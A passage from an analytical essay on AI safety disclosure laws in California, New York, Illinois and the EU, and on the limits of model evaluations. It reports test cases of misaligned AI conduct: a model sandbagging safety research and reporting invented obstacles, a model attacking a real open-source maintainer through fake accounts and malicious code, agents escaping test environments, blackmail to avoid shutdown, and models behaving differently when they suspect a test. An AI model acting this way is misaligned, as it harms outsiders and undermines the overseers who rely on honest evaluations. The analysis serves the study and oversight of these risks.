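Both passages cover the assessments, the results, the outside evaluator and the other steps, so both appear to satisfy the text of SB 53, although a court might read the word "summary" to require more. Both could also be true of the same model. The short version contains nothing that anybody could check, while the long version tells a specialist that Tern came within 0.02 of the company's threshold after a fairly modest effort, that an outside evaluator drew more capability from it than the company did, and that it sometimes suspected it was being tested.

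A layperson could misread either passage. The short one makes the model sound safe, while the long one describes theft, a near miss and a dissenting vote. If one company publishes the long version and a rival with a worse model publishes the short one, the more candid company may well look more dangerous. The law does nothing to correct that impression, which gives companies that foresee it a reason to keep their disclosures short.

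### False statements and broken promises

The short summary would be unlawful if it were materially false or misleading. That ban covers all frontier developers, and large ones also may not misrepresent how they follow their frameworks. According to a California Assembly analysis, an amendment to the bill exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Tern's developer could argue that "acceptably low" was a reasonable judgement about a model that scored below the mark and had safeguards. The state would then have to show that leaving out the 0.78 was itself misleading.

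The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the amendments. Every company the penalty covers has annual revenue above $500 million, so it takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the act without risking this fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a user who had relied on a false summary would have to sue under another law.

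A large developer can also incur the penalty for failing to follow its own framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, therefore describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. This gives the act more force than a rule that only required publication, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise it in vaguer terms, because an exact commitment is easier to break.

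In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity under its own framework. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. Fortune reported that the company considered the framework's wording ambiguous and thought the safeguards necessary only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. No penalty appears to have followed. Whoever was right, a user who had read the framework before the release could not have been sure whether OpenAI had promised these safeguards for the model.

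### New York and Illinois

New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

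The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects in their frameworks. That requirement for detail does not apply to test results, for which the act uses the same wording as California's law. Both reports on Tern would therefore seem to comply in New York too.

New York adds an agency that could change this. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, will administer the act. It may make rules, and it may consider further publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to use this power to require a standard set of results or a plain-language summary without a new statute. From 2028 it must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that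 includes whatever information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Large developers will fund the office. The state has already opened a portal for their registrations, and on 17 November 2026 its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Lawmakers there estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help researchers use software to compare many models, but only if companies report comparable results, rather than one reporting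 a score of 0.78 and another describing its result as "acceptably low".

The other addition is an annual independent audit, which large developers must undergo from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. A good result would therefore show that the company had published what it had to and kept its promises, but it would not establish that its models are safe.

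Law firms disagree about when Illinois's transparency reports begin. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duty to have a framework starts a year later. The Senate's version gives no separate date for the reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, puts them in 2028, while Wilson Sonsini reads most provisions as starting in 2027. Wilson Sonsini's reading fits the wording better, but it is a little odd, because the reports would summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This makes little practical difference, since any large developer should already be publishing the same information under California law.

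### The European Union

According to Kodama and Chen, the threshold for the EU AI Act's safety requirements is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies in other ways.

Unlike the state laws, the Code sets standards for the tests themselves. It says evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include a version with few safeguards, and enough staff, computing power and time. It recommends at least twenty business days, so Tern's outside evaluator, who had eight days, would have had a good case for more time. Developers should also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already evaluated this way. The Code also covers harmful manipulation,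 a danger to ordinary users that the American definitions leave out.

A company that has signed the Code sends a full Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under Measure 10.2, it must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. European law thus entitles users to less information than California law does, but gives the authorities much more. The difference for users is smaller in practice because anyone in Europe can download a system card that a company publishes for California.

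European officials also have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or $300 million, which is three hundred times California's limit for one violation. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

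| Law | Test results that the public must receive | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries in any format | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Summaries in any format, unless DIGIT adds rules | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Machine-readable summaries | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
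| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary, only if necessary for systemic risk | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Evidence for policymakers

The EU's rules are plainly meant for a regulator, but the intended audience of the American laws is less clear. California's legislature wrote about informing "the government and the public" and hoped that transparency would advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". "Competition" suggests customers who compare models, but none of its findings describes a user who reads a test result and acts on it.

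*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a more convincing account of SB 53's purpose. Policymakers who regulate AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. If that is the purpose, it matters little that most users cannot interpret a virology score.

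The Carnegie team's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 California report that proposed this approach, and other contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the confidential filings. The team is therefore not a detached observer, but its reading fits the text of the act better than the idea of a consumer guide does.

The best defence of the California act's narrowness is that tests go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on a set of known security flaws, so if California had written that test into law, developers would now be running and reporting a test that is no longer informative. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. A narrow law may also survive legal challenges more easily. xAI has already sued California over a different statute, on the disclosure of training data (Bloomberg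 Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

Those who think SB 53 is too weak can point to what it leaves out. Earlier proposals included a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Illinois has since required the independent audits that California's lawmakers dropped. Even Singer and colleagues, who broadly support SB 53, want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

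The critics have the stronger argument on comparability. Evidence is most useful to policymakers when they can compare it between companies and from year to year, but SB 53 lets every company choose its own tests and level of detail. Technology changes quickly, which is a good reason not to fix tests in a statute. An agency such as DIGIT could instead set a common core of results and revise it every year, rather than leaving the choice to the companies.

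### Federal proposals

SB 53 has no federal equivalent. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In December, the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Neither step requires companies to publish their test results.

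Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

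The clause in the draft that would override some state laws may matter most to readers of safety results. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal act with weak publication rules could leave the public with less information than it has now. Anthropic has conceded that the clause's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until it does, nobody can tell whether developers would still have to publish the reports that California requires.

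### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against misleading safety claims under its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

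Deception law is better suited to lay readers than SB 53 is. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The FTC can therefore consider what an ordinary customer would take "acceptably low" to mean, even if a specialist would know not to rely on it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. But a company can normally comply with a ban on deception without publishing any results.

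California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also turned to consumer law, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that the company had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

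Bonta probably made this choice for practical reasons. SB 53 allows only a penalty, while the other laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far less than $1 million, but the total could be large because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading claim, and OpenAI has a very large number of customers.

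The case also suggests how much a company can leave out of its published reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 does not require developers to publish such a count. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, but most kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual account of these incidents, but it will be anonymised, so users will not be able to tell which company's models were involved.

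## Why evaluation results are hard to interpret even for experts

A virologist who reads the long summary of Tern, the invented model, learns that it scored 0.78 on 40 virus tasks and that the company's mark was 0.80. She still can't tell whether Tern is safe. To get from the score to that conclusion, she has to assume five things:

1. The tasks are close enough to the real danger.
2. The testers drew out Tern's full ability.
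3. Tern behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. The testers made enough attempts.
5. Real danger begins at about 0.80 and not well below it.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published early statements of several of these assumptions in late 2024. *Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend such assumptions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but not that it lacks greater ability. Evaluators have since collected a good deal of evidence about whether the assumptions hold in practice, and much of it is discouraging.

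### Stand-ins for the real danger

A proxy test, such as Anthropic's virus tasks, is useful only if its results carry over to the real danger. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. They found recurring problems in what designers set out to measure, which tasks they chose and how they scored them, and concluded that these problems undermine claims based on the scores.

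In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI companies' tests for biological risk. Automatically marked benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three benchmarks were especially common, and they differed a lot in quality. Many questions in one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz. Part of another, LAB-Bench, asks the model to spot errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a terrorist could download the correct protocol.

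They had a higher opinion of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model on the test in June 2025, scored 43.8%.

By then, models had nearly reached the maximum on the other two benchmarks. Researchers call such a test saturated, and its scores no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Ho and Berg thought a model that did badly on these benchmarks probably added little risk, but they found a good score highly ambiguous, because making a biological weapon also takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which text questions barely test. They did not find these objections decisive, since virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people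 already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that nobody could rule out the danger, and that Anthropic had been largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring when the test is easier than the dangerous task. Anyone who could make a virus could presumably pass a quiz on the subject, so a model that fails the quiz presumably can't make one. Passing shows much less, because many people who pass could never make a virus. When the test is as hard as the real task, passing becomes the more informative result. Astra took full control of a hardened operating system, which is the dangerous task itself or something very close to it. If it had failed, it might still have been able to break into the many systems with weaker defences.

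A laboratory trial comparing volunteers who use a chatbot with volunteers who do not would test the danger more realistically than a quiz. Ho and Berg point out that it could still mislead in either direction. The volunteers are given equipment that a terrorist would have to acquire, which would make the chatbot look too dangerous, but they also have less time and much less determination than a terrorist, which would make it look too safe.

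### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Tern's outside evaluator drew more ability out of it than its developer did, and the same thing happens with real models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in 2026 that evaluators usually cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task. It also reported that raising the cap changes the agent's measured ability and even how fast the field appears to be advancing.

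A model's score also depends on how many tries it gets. Most of the hacking benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) count only success on a single try. Anthropic's test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency, allows eight tries, and OpenAI's simulated network attacks allow sixteen. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try at any task will score 5% if it gets one try. If it gets sixteen independent tries, it will score 56%, because its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^16. Both scores are correct, but the higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one to an attacker who will be caught after one mistake.

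METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or its maker. One of METR's main complaints was weak elicitation. It objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to act alone was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, and that the tests of whether the model could conceal its reasoning did not use further training, which might have made it better at concealment. Anthropic had also treated the model's score on one test, in which it secretly completes a suspicious side task, as roughly the best it could do, but METR expected that training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. Someone who had only the published score could not have known about either correction.

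Sometimes a model performs below its ability. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when given safety research. OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the problem in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the researchers' account of a follow-up experiment, in which they gave Astra matched coding tasks and described some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. One OpenAI researcher saw no evidence of a strategy and thought it simpler to suppose that the model finds such tasks dubious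 but does not openly refuse them. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who happened to use the safety description would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third.

Six months earlier, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported no confirmed sabotage of research in four models. That result may well have been correct, but nobody could have inferred from it how Astra, a later model, would behave.

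Testers can also overestimate ability. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets the marks without showing the skill. A very high score therefore needs checking too, preferably by someone who reads what the model did.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Testing what a model will do is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do, according to UK AISI, because the evaluator has to learn whether the model would misbehave if it had the chance. Most evaluators invent a situation and watch how the model behaves. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a fictional company in which a model could blackmail a man who planned to switch it off. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts how the researchers removed the harmless options one by one until blackmail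 was almost the only one left. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a way of showing people what the risk looks like. That is reasonable, but the study shows what a model may do when it has few other options without indicating how often it would be in that position. UK AISI researchers complained that many studies of this kind relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

An incident in UK AISI's own laboratory gave researchers a rare chance to compare a test with a real event. In July 2026, the institute was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could hack, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When it failed, it attacked a real person instead. It submitted malicious code to a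 software project and created fake accounts to press the volunteer who maintained the project into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target uses. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt failed and did no harm.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. The obvious explanation was an honest mistake, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly whether an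 attack would do harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. After sixteen, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is bad for an instruction this plain.

Anyone who had assessed Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have given it a good mark. The researchers found the same gap between answers and conduct in six of the seven models they tested this way, but its size depended on the wording. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning" because all the invalid arguments they found led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to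 continue. One such argument was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, so he must be an AI. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

They then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios to measure how common such attacks were. When a model stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning included an explanation for stopping.

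| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
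| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but that score does not show that either model is safe. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack when the task is easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but they are hard to interpret because it may have recognized that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not conclude that training had improved the newer models, which may behave better in general or only when they suspect they are being tested.

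Astra had the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so 32% could be too high. The researchers left Astra out of their replays of the July incident for this reason. A model can look better than it is when it suspects a test, and worse when it suspects a simulation. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 attacked a real man while calling him simulated.

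In UK AISI's scenarios, Astra attacked outsiders over four times as often as Sol. The order was reversed in OpenAI's bait test, where Sol often attacked nearby security systems and Astra never did. The two tests created different incentives to attack, and some of the difference may have arisen because Astra treated its surroundings as fake. A reader who saw only one test would wrongly expect the same model to attack more often in the other.

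Publishing a test can also weaken it. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one version of the 2025 scenario, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Several later Anthropic models never tried it, but Anthropic warned that knowledge of the famous test could have influenced those results.

Real use sometimes reveals problems or provides evidence that tests miss. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use within the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would have been less confident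 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer's launch-day report can't include evidence from public use.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model tries to break into a system 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is:

(1 − p)^20

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that it fails 20 independent attempts is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time. If ten people each made an independent attempt with that model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

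| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even the last row might not reassure the developer of a popular chatbot, because a 0.1% rate means a thousand successes in a million attempts. Refusal rates also have to be considered alongside the number of attempts. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's set. If jailbreaks succeed independently of each other, someone who tries ten has a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, though the answer may still be useless to them.

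A small sample could have missed some of what UK AISI found. Sol tried to deliver malicious code in 7% of runs, so a tester who did only 20 runs would have had a 23% chance of seeing no attempts. Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs, which raises that chance to 82%.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a model always attacks in one kind of situation out of ten and never in the others. A tester who picks one situation at random and runs it 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing no attacks. Picking 20 situations at random and running each once reduces that chance to 12%. This is why we learn more from UK AISI's 100 scenarios than we would from 100 runs of one scenario. Dependence can also make a model less dangerous than the calculations imply. If a 5% success rate means that the model can break into one system in twenty, ten attempts on the same system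 are no more likely to succeed than one.

Even a small sample can show that a behaviour occurs. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of simulations that Exame describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs of one scenario. At 95% confidence, its true rate in that scenario is at least 78%. But the researchers warned against using this evidence to rank models by general safety, because they had chosen the scenarios to find failures and had run each model only 20 times.

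Counting attempts is also useless if nobody notices the bad ones. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The second search deserves much more confidence than the first, but it relied on an Anthropic model to recognise misbehaviour by Anthropic models.

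### Where danger begins

The thresholds used to judge evaluation results are partly guesses. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, people who used only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at five times that score. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale. Anthropic was still the most open company in their study. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear thresholds for individual biological tests. Anthropic also admitted that it was unsure how an improvement in such a trial translates into real danger, which it estimated with a probabilistic model.

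Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Developers can have good reasons for such changes, since people learn more about a danger over time. But a reader who compares reports from two years needs to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

A model can also cross a safety threshold while posing little danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's August assessment of the risk that AI might speed up AI research too much for people to control. METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early warning is supposed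 to come before the danger does. A newspaper reader who saw only one of them would get half of METR's view.

### Outsiders judge the evidence on Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability and restricted it to selected organisations. Some people thought the company was exaggerating to impress customers and investors. Epoch AI tried to settle the question using public evidence, and its analysis shows how much a capable outsider can learn from such evidence.

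Epoch first separated finding flaws in software from writing exploits, the attacks that use those flaws. The announcement had treated these two skills together. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap a little, so it is less certain that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 than that both were ahead of the trend.

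To build the index, Epoch had to make judgements that a lay reader would not notice. One benchmark contains 898 real flaws, but its designers estimated privately that only 60% to 70% could lead to the kind of takeover the test requires. Epoch therefore counted a score of 65% as full marks. It also checked that any cap of 50% or more gave much the same result.

The analysis also explained why sceptics had reached a different answer, even though they had read the published scores correctly. Mythos Preview had two versions, and some of the scores came from the early one, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks in use at the time were also nearly saturated.

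The evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws was striking but hard to interpret. Reports of serious flaws in software from 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and people who search harder will find more flaws with almost any tool. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and their leader saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools they already had. Epoch concluded that the model was clearly a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws remained uncertain and might consist mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

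That verdict is probably right, and nobody could have improved on it much by rereading the same results. Measuring Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws would require giving an older model the same code and budget. UK AISI tested the model directly and also got mixed results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, particularly in attacks with many stages. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could do serious damage to well-defended systems, as Quinn reported.

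Other informed readers were even less sure. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50", after making a video that critics considered alarmist. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much human help it had.

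### How far specialists agree

No published study appears to have measured how often specialists given the same AI safety results reach the same conclusion. Such a study would be fairly cheap, and its findings would matter to anyone who relies on specialists to interpret results for the public. For now, the best evidence comes from cases where two competent teams have examined the same model.

Experts tend to agree on the numbers and disagree about the explanation. Kumari reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This fits UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models it tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better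 because they were better trained or because they recognized that they were being tested. A customer deciding whether to trust the newer models needs to know which explanation is right.

Specialists can also share a conclusion without accepting each other's reasons. METR graded the main claims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. It accepted the overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning for two of the four central claims. It was uncertain whether to believe one of them, that the model could not have hidden bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also assessed eight ways in which sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, and METR agreed with its assessment of five and mostly agreed on the other three.

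Experts sometimes disagree even about what terms like "saturated" mean. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because models had overtaken human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model still got more than half the test wrong. They also noted that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what virologists agree on, so it is unclear how high a perfect model could score.

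Published agreement may overstate real agreement, as METR has acknowledged. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running on their own without permission. It concludes that such agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Although the companies gave METR unusually good access, METR lists reasons for caution about the report. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Companies could remove private information, and METR did not always mention these removals. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

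*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw a great deal of private evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Without that evidence, other specialists cannot check whether they would have reached METR's conclusion.

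### Why the results are still worth having

A safety evaluation result can be real even when it is badly interpreted, though some people conclude from these problems that the evaluations are worthless. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the field was "in disarray". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed tests for scheming as flawed and, with some justification, as designed to attract headlines.

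A strong positive result shows that a model can do something, or sometimes does it, under stated conditions. Once Astra had broken out of a hardened browser, no number of later failures could show that it was unable to do so. The evaluator must still rule out cheating and specify which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were off. Learning how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use takes further work. But a company or government has good reason to act on such a result when it learns of it.

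A negative result means that particular testers, with a certain amount of effort, found no danger in one version of a model. How reassuring that is depends on how often the test would miss a dangerous model, which Bayes' rule can illustrate with invented figures. Suppose a specialist thinks, before any test, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that it flags | Safe models that it flags | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after no flag |
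|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard task close to the real danger | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| The same task, when models often recognise the test | 20% | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| An easy quiz | 99% | 80% | 24% | 1% |

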